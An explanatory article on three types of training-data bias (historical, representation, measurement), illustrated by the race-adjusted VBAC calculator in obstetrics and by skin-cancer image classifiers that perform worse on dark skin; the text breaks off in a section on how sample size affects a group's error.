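# Historical, Representation and Measurement Bias in Training Data, with Clinical Cases

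## The three types of data bias and how they are defined

In machine learning, data bias means faults in training data, or in the world behind the data, that lead a model to fail or harm some groups of people. Researchers commonly sort these faults into three types. Historical bias occurs when the data accurately record an unjust world. Representation bias occurs when the sample includes too few people from some groups, and measurement bias occurs when the recorded quantity is a poor proxy for the one that matters. The distinction matters in medicine, where hospitals use models to estimate who is ill and who needs extra care, because a remedy that works on one type may have no effect on another.

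"Bias" has many other senses. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by shared words, on 6,520 research articles and found no common meaning. Some research communities treat bias as a social and ethical problem, while others use the word for a statistical parameter that engineers can tune.

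The three types in their present form come from Harini Suresh and John Guttag, two computer scientists at MIT. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) listed six sources of harm. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) added a seventh, learning bias (training choices that widen gaps in performance). Besides learning bias and the three data types, the later list contains aggregation bias (one model for groups that need different ones), evaluation bias (test data or scores that hide failures) and deployment bias (use of a model outside its intended purpose).

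### Features, labels and samples

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into a prediction, and a computer works out the rule from past examples. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the process with a bank that wants a model for approving loans. The bank first chooses a target population, such as everyone who lives in one state or everyone who has applied for a loan before. It then gathers records on some of those people, who make up the development sample. Each record contains features, the model's inputs (income, occupation, debt history), and a label, the outcome to predict (whether the person repaid an earlier loan).

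Out of 1,000 records, the team might use 600 to train the model, 100 to compare versions of it and 300 for a final test. During training, the computer adjusts the model to shrink the gap between its predictions and the labels, which are the only standard of correctness. If the bank's files wrongly list some borrowers as defaulters, training pushes the model towards those errors. The 300 test records come from the same files, so the test scores the model as correct when it repeats these errors.

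The bank then applies the model to the use population, the people who ask for a loan. These people may not resemble the development sample.

Suresh and Guttag set out these steps because they think the common complaint that "data is biased" is too vague to act on. That description treats a dataset as a finished object and hides the choices people made in producing it. Their categories are meant to identify the step where a problem starts.

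### Historical bias

Suresh and Guttag define historical bias as harm that can arise even from data that is "perfectly measured and sampled", because the world itself leads the model to produce harmful outputs. Their 2019 example is an image search for "CEO". Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results showing 5% women would have been accurate. Whether the results should match that figure cannot be decided from the data. Google changed its results to show more women.

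The 2019 text calls historical bias "a normative concern with the state of the world", which sets it apart from representation and measurement bias. A researcher can in principle find representation bias by counting the people in a sample, and measurement bias by comparing a measurement with a better one. To find historical bias, someone has to judge that accurately recorded conditions are unjust, or at least that a model should not reproduce them. Suresh and Guttag say this takes knowledge of how discrimination has worked in a given field over time.

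*Sex and gender differences and biases in artificial intelligence* (Cirillo, Catuara-Solarz et al., 2020) gives HIV as a medical example. A dataset can correctly record that the infection is more common among gay and bisexual men. The harm comes when a model's users interpret this link, or the model's outputs present it, as inherent in those men.

### Representation bias

The 2021 definition of representation bias has two parts: the development sample contains too few people from some group, and the model then performs badly for some of the people on whom it is used. Suresh and Guttag describe three ways it can arise.

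A team can choose a target population that differs from the use population. For example, data that represents Boston well may not represent Indianapolis, and 30-year-old data from Boston may no longer represent the city.

A team can also choose the right population, sample it perfectly, and still end up with too few members of a minority. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. In a proportional sample of 1,000 such adults, about 50 would be pregnant and 950 would not. The random error in an estimated rate shrinks with the square root of the number of people sampled, so an estimate for the pregnant group is roughly 4.4 times as uncertain as the same estimate for the others.

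Training can make this worse. In the notation of the 2019 text, the computer looks for the function *f* with the lowest expected loss, E[J(*f*(x), y)], where J scores each error and the average is taken over the training data. With a 95-to-5 split, that average equals 0.95 times the loss among people who are not pregnant plus 0.05 times the loss among those who are. Lowering the first loss by 1 point therefore counts as an improvement even if it raises the second by 18. This trade-off arises only when no single function can fit both groups well, and in that case representation bias overlaps with aggregation bias.

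Statisticians would find no selection bias in this sample, since its make-up matches the population exactly. But according to the 2019 text, representation bias can occur even when the training distribution is identical to the true one. A sample that mirrors the population therefore doesn't always solve the problem, and a hospital may have to recruit a larger share of pregnant patients than the population contains.

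The third route is an uneven sampling method. For example, a team may want to model an infectious disease in all adults but have medical data only on people considered ill enough to send for further screening. A related problem, called selective labels, occurs when the outcome is known only for people selected by an earlier decision, such as whether to order a test.

Lopsided samples are easy to find in biomedical data. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of 2,399 people who publicly shared their genotypes from the testing company 23andMe. Of these, 2,098 were European, 58 Asian and 50 African.

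A model can still perform well for a group that makes up a small share of its training data. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024) trained four kinds of model to recognise the onset of childhood obesity in the health records of 9,554 children from the Philadelphia area. White children made up 60.1% of the sample and Black children 25.3%, yet the models performed better for Black children, and also for children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They hypothesise that the diagnoses most closely tied to obesity appeared more often in those children's records. By the 2021 definition, a small share of the sample would not be enough to call this representation bias.

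### Measurement bias

Model-builders often care about things they cannot record directly, such as creditworthiness. Suresh and Guttag call these constructs and the measurements used in their place, such as credit scores, proxies. Measurement bias arises when a proxy reflects its construct poorly or when the process that generates the proxy differs between groups. When the faulty proxy is the label, researchers also call this label bias.

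Suresh and Guttag give three ways for a proxy to fail:

1. It oversimplifies the construct. A college that wants to admit students who will succeed may use grade point average as its label, and so ignore other signs of success that matter more in some parts of the population.
2. The method of measurement varies across groups. If a company counts errors to judge the quality of its factory workers, and inspects one site more often than the others, it will find more errors there. The higher count can then prompt still more inspections.
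3. The accuracy of measurement varies across groups. Medical datasets often use "diagnosed with condition X" in place of "has condition X", and doctors misdiagnose or under-diagnose some groups more than others. Conditions that depend on an assessment of pain are one example.

The factory and diagnosis examples are similar, but their records are wrong in different ways. In the factory, every error the inspectors count may be real, and the distortion comes from how hard they looked. A missed diagnosis puts a false entry in the patient's file.

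Measurement bias and historical bias can affect the same data, as they do in criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, relied on arrests as a stand-in for crime. Police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there, which is measurement bias. Even a perfect record of crime might show more crime in poorer neighbourhoods for historical reasons, as Suresh and Guttag note in the 2019 text, and a model built on it could still do harm.

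### The formal picture

Suresh and Guttag turn these definitions into a chain of steps from the world to the model. Here is their notation applied to a model that detects heart attacks.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a heart-attack model |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y | The feature and label constructs | The patient's true condition; whether a heart attack happened |
| s | The sampling step, from target population to development sample | Which patients' records reach the researcher |
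| r | The measurement step from X to the recorded features X′ | The questions, tests and coding that turn symptoms into data |
| t | The measurement step from Y to the recorded label Y′ | The diagnosis that a clinician enters |

The researcher wants to learn the function from X to Y across the whole target population, but the computer learns a function from X′ to Y′ in the development sample. Each type of bias contributes to the difference between these functions at a different point. Historical bias is present in the distribution of X and Y themselves, before any sampling or measurement. Representation bias comes from the choice of target population or from s, and measurement bias comes from r and t.

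Under this scheme, collecting more data in the same way should not help with measurement bias or historical bias. If r or t is faulty, the extra records will have the same fault. If the distribution of X and Y is the problem, a larger sample will reproduce that distribution more faithfully. More data can help with representation bias, but only if r and t are acceptable, and Suresh and Guttag point out that people who use this remedy usually leave that assumption unstated.

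For measurement bias, they suggest better measurement or more careful labelling. For historical bias, they suggest that a team might deliberately over-sample or under-sample so that the dataset does not reproduce the world's existing pattern. To do this, the team needs some idea of what a better distribution would look like, which it cannot get from data about the present world.

In 2019, Suresh and Guttag placed historical bias in r and t, alongside measurement bias, and concluded that changing s would probably help with neither. In 2021 they moved historical bias to the distribution of X and Y, which made deliberate re-sampling a possible remedy. The later placement fits the definition better because, under that definition, historical bias can exist even when measurement is perfect, so it cannot be a fault in measurement.

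### Two colleagues and one remedy

The 2021 text opens with an invented story. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses a larger share of them in women than in men (a higher false negative rate). Suspecting that the data has too few examples of women who had heart attacks, the researcher adds more and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. A co-worker is building a model to screen applicants for lab technician jobs, using their résumés and the ratings people gave earlier candidates. This model rates women as suitable much less often than men. The co-worker adds data on many more women but sees no improvement.

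The heart-attack model and the hiring model both performed worse for women, and the two colleagues tried the same fix. According to Suresh and Guttag, the heart-attack model lacked data on women, while the hiring model used the wrong label. Its label was human ratings, which are a proxy for actual qualification, and the raters' judgments let the model discriminate.

A hypothetical example shows why the extra data was useless in the second case. Suppose raters approve 80% of qualified men but only 60% of equally qualified women. With data on 100 qualified women, the model would estimate their approval rate at 60%, give or take about 5 percentage points. With data on 10,000, it would still estimate 60%, give or take half a point. The extra data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it towards 80%.

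The story makes its main point well, but it does not distinguish measurement bias from historical bias. The failure of new data to help is evidence against a simple shortage of data, but the framework predicts that failure for both biases. If women had been shut out of technical training and really did have less experience on average, the co-worker would have seen the same result even with fair ratings.

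The heart-attack half also has a weakness, because the researcher added only women who had had heart attacks, which raises the proportion of positive cases among women in the training data. A model can respond by predicting heart attacks in women more often, which would lower the false negative rate and raise the number of false alarms without the model getting any better at recognizing women's symptoms. The 2019 version of the story was a better example in this respect, because an engineer with a smile detector collected pictures of women until the numbers of men and women were equal. Adding records works in the 2021 story only because the labels are sound. If doctors had missed many of the women's heart attacks, more records of the same kind would have repeated those errors.

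### Where others draw the lines

Suresh and Guttag call their categories "not mutually exclusive", so one dataset can have several types of bias at once. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems in general as preexisting, technical or emergent. Suresh and Guttag think preexisting bias might correspond to historical bias when it refers to social stereotypes that end up in a dataset. Emergent bias has no counterpart among the three types of data bias, because it appears only after people start using a system, as the users or their values change.

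Mehrabi and colleagues list 23 types of bias. They keep historical, representation and measurement bias from the 2019 paper, but list population, sampling and self-selection bias separately, though all three could fall under representation bias in Suresh and Guttag's scheme. They place the types around a loop from data to algorithm to user and back to data, and describe them as "intertwined", since a model's decisions shape the records that train the next model.

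Researchers disagree more deeply about how to classify under-diagnosis. Campbell and colleagues divide the faults of raw health records into pernicious, measurement and sampling bias, where pernicious bias reflects existing prejudice and disparity. They discuss under-diagnosis in vulnerable groups, along with poor access to insurance, as a product of those disparities. Suresh and Guttag use under-diagnosis as an example of measurement bias. Both are right about the facts, but Campbell and colleagues focus on unequal care as the cause of the false record, while Suresh and Guttag focus on diagnosis as the step at which it became false. Knowing the step is more useful for repairing a model because it identifies the column of data that needs replacing, though knowing the cause may matter more for preventing further false records.

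Clinical studies with unrepresentative participants have also been classified under several types of bias. In *Ethical Framework for Harnessing the Power of AI in Healthcare and Beyond*, Nasir, Khan and Bai (2023) classify trials that enrol mostly White men as historical bias, which they consider a human bias, and trials that recruit in cities and miss rural patients as representation bias. They classify a diabetes study with mostly urban patients as population bias and a drug study that leaves out older adults as sampling bias. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, all four fail to cover the use population.

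There is some reason to call the first one historical, since exclusion from trials often has a long history. Cirillo and colleagues trace part of the shortage of women in trials to policies meant to protect women of childbearing age. That history explains how the sample became unbalanced, but a model-builder would still have to fix the sample.

Some definitions of measurement bias are broader than others. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, applies the term whenever features and labels are proxies for the target construct, which would cover much medical data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reserves it for proxies that depend on a sensitive characteristic such as race or sex. Suresh and Guttag's definition falls between the two, since it also includes proxies that are equally poor for everyone. Sources also differ on missing variables. The 2019 text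 allowed measurement bias to include features that "leave out important factors", whereas Mehrabi and colleagues and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* treat omitted variable bias as a separate type. Cirillo and colleagues classify the use of spending as a proxy for health as "algorithmic bias", although the fault lies in the choice of a recorded quantity.

Similar hiring models have been classified under different types of bias. Amazon built a recruitment tool that marked women down. Nasir and colleagues attribute this to training data that came mostly from men, which suggests representation bias. In Suresh and Guttag's story, a different but similar hiring model has measurement bias. Correcting the representation bias would require more women's résumés, while correcting the measurement bias would require a better label than past recruiters' opinions.

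The data may not show which type of bias is present. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* warns that an unrepresentative sample can create spurious correlations between a sensitive characteristic and other traits, similar to those that historical injustice produces. In its account, identifying historical bias also depends on a prior assumption that the groups have equal underlying potential. Two types of bias can sometimes produce identical records, and a researcher then has to examine how people collected the data and whom they left out.

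## A childbirth calculator that used race

A calculator that American obstetricians used from 2007 to 2021 is probably the clearest clinical case of historical bias. It estimated the chance that a woman with one earlier caesarean would give birth vaginally if she attempted labour. Hospitals record this outcome almost without error, because a birth is either vaginal or surgical. The calculator nonetheless estimated a lower chance for Black and Hispanic women than for White women of the same age, weight and obstetric history.

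Vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) spares the mother an operation, shortens her recovery and lowers the risk of complications in later pregnancies. A failed attempt ends in an unplanned caesarean, which is more dangerous than a planned one. Attempting labour and scheduling a caesarean can both be reasonable, so a woman may choose between them based on her estimated chance of success.

### The terms for race and ethnicity

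*Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (Grobman, Lai and colleagues, 2007) used the records of 7,660 women who attempted labour at 19 academic hospitals over four years. Each woman had had one earlier caesarean and was carrying a single baby, head down, at full term. The records came from the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a research group funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

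The model is a logistic regression. It adds up one term for each feature, and the total is the logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, list the terms for race and ethnicity beside those for earlier births:

| Feature | Term in the log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.671 | × 0.51 |
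| Hispanic | −0.680 | × 0.51 |
| Earlier vaginal birth | +0.888 | × 2.43 |
| Earlier VBAC | +1.003 | × 2.73 |

The other features were age, body mass index (BMI) and whether the earlier caesarean followed a labour that had stopped progressing. Medical Algorithms' *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Calculator* gives a points version that subtracts 7 points if the patient is Black, 0.391 for each year of age and 0.6 for each unit of BMI. Being Black therefore lowered the score as much as being 18 years older or having a BMI almost 12 units higher.

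In *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms*, Kimani (2024) reports that one sample patient's chance of success is 64.5% without the race term and 48.2% with it. The race term in the table multiplies the odds of success by 0.51, which lowers them from 1.82 (64.5%) to 0.93 (48.2%).

For *Automating Racism*, Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024) studied 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites. One patient's score also depended on the race entered. She had a Hispanic mother and a White father, and scored 40% as Hispanic or 56% as White. Her obstetrician asked if she was sure about being Hispanic, since marking it would "knock you down a few points". At one site, doctors offered a VBAC only to women who scored above 63%. Kimani's sample patient would have qualified there only if the race term was left out.

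### Why an accurate model learns the gap

Imagine two groups of women with the same clinical profile. In the first group 70% of attempts succeed, and in the second only 60% do, because those women receive worse care. Let *p* be the true success rate in a group and *q* the model's prediction. A success produces a squared error of (1 − *q*)² and a failure produces *q*², so the expected error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

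The last part doesn't depend on the prediction, so the error is smallest when *q* equals *p*, which is 60% for the second group. A model that predicted 70% would have an expected error 0.01 higher in that group, and training would lower the prediction toward 60%. Logistic regression uses a different error formula, but its minimum is also at the true rate.

Suppose doctors encourage an attempt only when the prediction is above 65%. If the developers had records on 100 women from the second group, chance alone would lift the estimate above 65% in about 15% of samples. With 1,000 women, this would happen in fewer than one in 1,000 samples. More data therefore makes the unequal advice more certain, even if the developers make no technical mistake.

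### How the advice enters the next records

The advice also affects which women attempt labour. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 women, half of whom attempted labour before the calculator existed. Once doctors use it, 60% of the women they encourage attempt labour, but only 20% of those they discourage.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of success | 70% | 60% |
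| Attempts before the calculator | 500 | 500 |
| Vaginal births before | 350 | 300 |
| Attempts after | 600 | 200 |
| Vaginal births after | 420 | 120 |

The gap in vaginal births grows from 50 to 300, although care during labour hasn't changed. In the new records, 70% and 60% of attempts succeeded, exactly as the calculator predicted. Checking the calculator against these records leaves out the women whom doctors talked out of labour, because nobody knows how their labours would have ended, a problem known as selective labels.

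The second group's share of recorded attempts also falls from half to a quarter, so historical bias has begun to produce representation bias. In the next pregnancy, 420 women in the first group but only 120 in the second get the large bonus for an earlier VBAC. The rest have now had two caesareans, and the calculator covers only women who have had one. If low expectations also led doctors to end labour sooner, the second group's success rate would drop below 60%, and the next model would be fitted to the lower rate.

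Rubashkin and colleagues found parts of this loop in practice. They cite a national survey of nurse-midwives in which 40% reported that the doctors they worked with required the calculator, and 21% reported cutoffs that prohibited or discouraged VBAC. In their own interviews, they found that some doctors who used cutoffs steered low-scoring Black and Hispanic patients towards caesareans. They also conclude that the calculator reduced VBAC attempts among these patients, but a study of 31 patients without a comparison group can't establish that. Most of their data also came from two sites that had no cutoffs. One Black patient with a score of 12% attempted labour with her doctor's support and gave birth vaginally.

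### Removing race from the model

A model without race terms predicts the average success rate of everyone who shares the remaining features. If 80% of those women belong to the first group and 20% to the second, the average is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68%, so both groups are now above the 65% threshold. The prediction is 8 points too high for the second group and 2 points too low for the first. Removing race therefore makes the advice equal but reduces calibration within each group.

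This works only if the other features don't reveal which group a woman is in. Suppose the records include a condition that has no effect on labour, and 80% of women with it are in the second group. The model will predict 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 62% for women with that condition, and doctors will discourage them much as before.

The calculator's remaining features carry some information about race, but it doesn't always lower Black women's scores. In May 2026, *Disparities in indication for primary cesarean delivery* reported that Black women had a much lower risk than White women of a first caesarean because the baby had stopped descending (relative risk ratio 0.37), but almost twice the risk of one because of worrying signs in the baby (1.91). The calculator lowers a woman's score if her earlier labour stopped progressing, so this difference should raise Black women's scores on average.

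Developers can also reweight the training records, giving some more influence than others, to weaken the link between group and outcome. Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022) review a study of postpartum depression in which reweighting reduced the racial disparity more than removing race did (*Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*).

In 2021 the MFMU Network chose to remove race from the calculator. The new version uses age, height, weight, obstetric history, the reason for the earlier caesarean and treated high blood pressure. The developers found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.75, the same as for the old version. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen woman who gave birth vaginally above a randomly chosen woman who did not, and guessing would score 0.5. Removing race therefore did not measurably reduce the calculator's ability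 to rank patients.

A good AUC doesn't guarantee that the predicted percentages are right. In *Validation of a Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery Prediction Model*, Misgan, Gedefaw and colleagues (2020) tested the old model without its race terms on 268 women in Addis Ababa. The AUC was again 0.75, but the median predicted chance of a vaginal birth was 81.5%, and only 69.4% of the women had one.

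*Validation of a new calculator* compared the old and new versions on 225 patients, of whom 83 were Black or Hispanic. The average prediction for those 83 was 60% with the old version and 69% with the new one, while 76% of them succeeded. With so few women, the margin of error around 76% is about 9 points, which includes the new prediction but not the old one. The race terms made the calculator less accurate for these patients, so the gap in the original records had not carried over to them.

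### What changed after 2021

Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, compared US births before and after the revision and found no change in how often women attempted or had a VBAC, overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. Success rates still differed, at 77.2% for White women, 75.0% for Hispanic women, 71.0% for Asian women and 67.0% for Black women.

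In log-odds, the gap between Black and White women in these figures is 0.51, not far from the old term of 0.671. The gap between Hispanic and White women is only 0.12, while the old term was 0.680. These raw rates are not adjusted for clinical profile, but they suggest that the old ethnicity term would now badly understate Hispanic women's chances.

Foley, Blee and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts*, found that attempts at labour after a caesarean in one health system rose from 33.3% of eligible births in the three years before the pandemic to 44.9% in the three years after the revision. But White patients' attempts also rose, from 27.9% to 40.0%, and removing the race terms should not have raised their scores, so something else probably caused much of the increase. Black patients in this system were already attempting labour more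 often than White patients before the revision (46.7% against 27.9%), so if the feedback loop operated there, it was not strong enough to reverse that difference.

The national figures may have stayed flat because some clinicians had already stopped using the calculator or had begun entering every patient as White, as Rubashkin and colleagues heard in their interviews. The calculator may also have influenced attempts less than its critics assumed.

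### Historical bias or measurement bias?

The calculator fits the definition of historical bias if it is meant to predict outcomes under current care. But race may have stood in for things the records left out, which would make this a measurement problem. *How Should Clinicians Respond to Race-Based Algorithms as Sources of Iatrogenic Harm?* (Kane, Bervell and colleagues, 2022) describes race in such tools as shorthand for historical, social, cultural or economic influences. Vyas and colleagues note that marital status and insurance type also correlated with VBAC success in the original study, yet the developers left both out of the calculator.

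Where a woman gives birth is a plausible missing exposure. *Examining provider practice-level disparities in delivery outcomes* compared groups of providers, adjusting for age, BMI, earlier births and other factors. Women in one group had 0.6 times the odds of success of women in the reference group, close to the effect of the calculator's race term. Caesarean rates in low-risk first births range from 4% to 70% across American institutions, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Cesarean Birth Trends in the United States*. Results are not always worse where more patients are Black. *Association Between Trial of Labor and Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Odds* (Nguemeni Tiako, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that VBAC is more likely at hospitals that serve a high proportion of Black people, possibly because more women there attempt labour.

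A researcher could test this explanation by adding the missing exposures to the model. If the race term then shrank towards zero, race had been a poor proxy for those exposures, and the remedy would be to record them directly. But a model that included the hospital would still predict lower chances at hospitals with worse care. If Black women gave birth at those hospitals more often, part of the gap would return. That would again be historical bias, although a patient could change hospitals or the hospital could change its practice.

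The label is open to a similar objection. It records whether a vaginal birth happened, which depends partly on how long doctors let a labour continue. In Foley and colleagues' data, the reasons for failed attempts included "maternal status", a category that ranged from exhaustion to a ruptured uterus and depended partly on a clinician's judgment. Five of the 11 patients in it were Black, too few to establish a pattern. If the construct is whether a woman could give birth vaginally with good care, the recorded birth is a proxy and the calculator has label bias. No better label is available, because nobody can observe how the same labour would have gone under different care.

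Even the 2021 version may have measurement bias in how it records earlier caesareans. Rubashkin and colleagues point out that it treats them all as medically necessary, although Black and Hispanic women may have more unnecessary ones, so the same entry could mean different things in different groups. In an earlier article, Rubashkin (2022) argued that use of the calculator had never been race neutral.

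Historical bias still seems the best description of the original calculator. It estimated the chance of a recorded event, and the records were correct. The case for measurement bias depends on using the calculator to estimate something else, such as a woman's chance of that event under equal care.

### Accurate predictions and informed choice

Supporters of the race terms could argue that a woman deciding whether to attempt labour deserves the most accurate estimate available. The usual alternative was to quote every patient a range of 60% to 90%. MFMU research had found that women who attempted labour with scores below 60% had twice the morbidity of women with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean. If a Black woman's true chance is 60%, telling her 68% might lead her to accept a risk she would have refused.

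Critics reply that the number presents unequal care as a fact about the patient. *Race, Risk, and the VBAC Calculator* (Blog of the APA, 2026) says that percentages like these "feel like facts". In Rubashkin and colleagues' study, one Black patient had to press her obstetrician to explain why she should have a caesarean, and the obstetrician listed her weight, race and age. She would not learn from that answer that the race term might reflect how hospitals had treated other women. A race term can be useful when it corrects a faulty input, such as a pulse oximeter reading that is too high in patients with dark skin, but the calculator's race terms corrected no such error.

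The argument from accuracy supports telling a woman her chance of success, but not refusing her a trial of labour because that chance is below a cutoff, especially as the absolute risks are small. The argument also depends on the estimate being accurate for her hospital today. The MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* page shows that the current calculator still relies on data from births between 1999 and 2002, and warns users not to base a decision on it alone.

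The health effects of this choice may also differ by group. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that Black and Latinx patients had higher rates of severe complications with a planned caesarean than with a VBAC, while the rates were similar for White patients. This comparison leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show that attempting labour is safer overall, but it suggests that the women whose scores the calculator lowered had more to gain from a successful attempt.

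## Skin-image classifiers trained on few pictures of dark skin

Skin-cancer classifiers, which estimate from a picture whether a mole or other lesion is malignant, have become the usual example of representation bias because their developers had hardly any pictures of dark skin. Patients with darker skin already tend to have later-stage melanoma at diagnosis and lower survival (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024, *Bias in medical AI*), so a classifier that misses their cancers would add to an existing disadvantage.

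### The public image sets

In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) searched for every public image set that a developer could use to build a skin-image classifier, and found 21 open sets with 106,950 images. Dermatologists usually record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). Only 2,236 of the images came with a skin type, and another 200 came from a set whose patients were all type II or III. Of these 2,436 images, ten showed type V skin and one showed type VI.

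Nobody knows the skin types in the other 104,514 images. Their origins suggest that few show dark skin, since 11 of the 14 datasets with a reported country of origin came only from Europe, North America and Oceania, and none came from Africa.

No public image set contained a biopsy-confirmed cancer on dark skin, so developers who tested a classifier on public images could not measure how many such cancers it missed.

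### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test set to fill this gap. The Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) set has 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford doctors biopsied between 2010 and 2020, including 207 of skin types V–VI (48 cancers) and 208 of types I–II (49 cancers). Where possible, the researchers matched each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin that had the same diagnosis and came from a patient of the same sex and similar age.

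They tested three classifiers. ModelDerm was available online, DeepDerm was the team's reconstruction of a well-known 2017 system, and they trained the third on HAM10000, a public set of 10,015 images. The table gives each classifier's AUC; an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM10000 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test data | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| DDI, light skin (I–II) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
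| DDI, dark skin (V–VI) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Common diseases only, light skin | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Common diseases only, dark skin | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| After fine-tuning, light skin | – | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| After fine-tuning, dark skin | – | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DeepDerm did no better than chance on dark skin. It caught 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. It also wrongly flagged fewer benign lesions on dark skin (32%, against 62% on light skin), so it generally gave lesions on dark skin lower scores. One possible reason is that a model trained on light skin learns to detect a dark patch against a light background, and that contrast is weaker on dark skin.

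The classifiers did badly on DDI mainly for reasons other than skin tone. Even on light skin, all three scored at least 0.20 lower than on their original test data, and on dark skin they scored another 0.09 to 0.15 lower. DDI contains ordinary clinic photographs, whereas HAM10000 contains only dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument. DDI also has more rare diseases.

Rare diseases complicate the comparison between skin tones. The matching kept the number of cancers nearly equal, but 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were common types, compared with only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. When the team left out rare diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared. The other two models still had gaps of 0.09 and 0.13, but with only 16 dark-skin cancers left, the margins of error for light and dark skin overlapped. ModelDerm's developers had used images of White and Asian patients,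 while the other two models were trained mostly on images of White patients.

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model by continuing to train them on 60% of DDI, which included about 124 images of dark skin. They held back 20% for testing. On average across 20 random splits, the gap in performance between light and dark skin closed.

Fine-tuning also exposed the models to Stanford's cameras and mix of diseases, so this result doesn't prove that the dark-skin images made the difference. The study didn't fine-tune a model on light-skin images alone, which would have separated these effects. Still, the HAM10000 model gained 0.20 on dark skin and only 0.02 on light skin. Training on images from Stanford's cameras should have helped with both groups, so the larger gain on dark skin probably came from the dark-skin images themselves or the rare cancers among them.

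### Models and image sets of 2025 and 2026

Developers now have more varied images. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) cites a dataset from sub-Saharan Africa and another from India. But mainstream models still rely heavily on HAM10000 and the similar ISIC archive, according to *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*.

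In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, Tjiu and Lu (2025) combined the results of 18 studies and found that the typical AUC rose from about 0.83 in 2020–2021 to 0.89 in 2024–2025. Six of the studies reported results by skin tone, with a combined AUC of 0.89 for types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. The darker group includes type IV, so the gap for the darkest skin may be larger.

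*Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports a similar difference in a smaller test of SkinGPT-4, a language model that interprets skin images. A dermatologist rated the model's output, and its diagnostic accuracy differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, question whether skin tone is the main problem. They compared a model trained on HAM10000 and ISIC images of cancers and moles with two models trained on broader dermatology data (DermLIP and MONET) and a general-purpose vision model (DINOv3). They kept each model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers within each category, averaged across categories.

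On DDI, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.18. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3 did worst on the darkest. Each of the three groups had only 55 to 77 test images, so chance alone would produce some gap.

Unfamiliar diseases had a larger effect. The cancer model's balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 on familiar conditions to 0.21 on SCIN, a dataset dominated by rashes, infections and other conditions that were largely missing from the model's training data. Random guessing among SCIN's seven categories would score about 0.14. Part of the fall may have come from the switch from dermoscopic images to ordinary photographs, but earlier evidence also suggests that unfamiliar diseases reduce accuracy. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar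 data to 58.8% on more varied data, and diagnoses absent from training were especially difficult.

A lack of eczema images is also representation bias, but it needs a different remedy, because adding melanomas on dark skin would not teach a model to recognise eczema. With ten labelled examples per category, DermLIP reached 0.41 on SCIN and the cancer model reached 0.19. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that a clinic with few labelled images should start from a model with broad dermatology training.

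### How sample size affects a group's error

A group's error can be split into a floor that remains however much data a team collects, and a sampling part that shrinks as the group's sample grows. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, write this as

error(*n*) = *δ* + *αn*^(−*β*),

where *n* is the number of training examples from the group, *δ* is the floor, and *α* and *β* set the size of the sampling part and how fast it shrinks.

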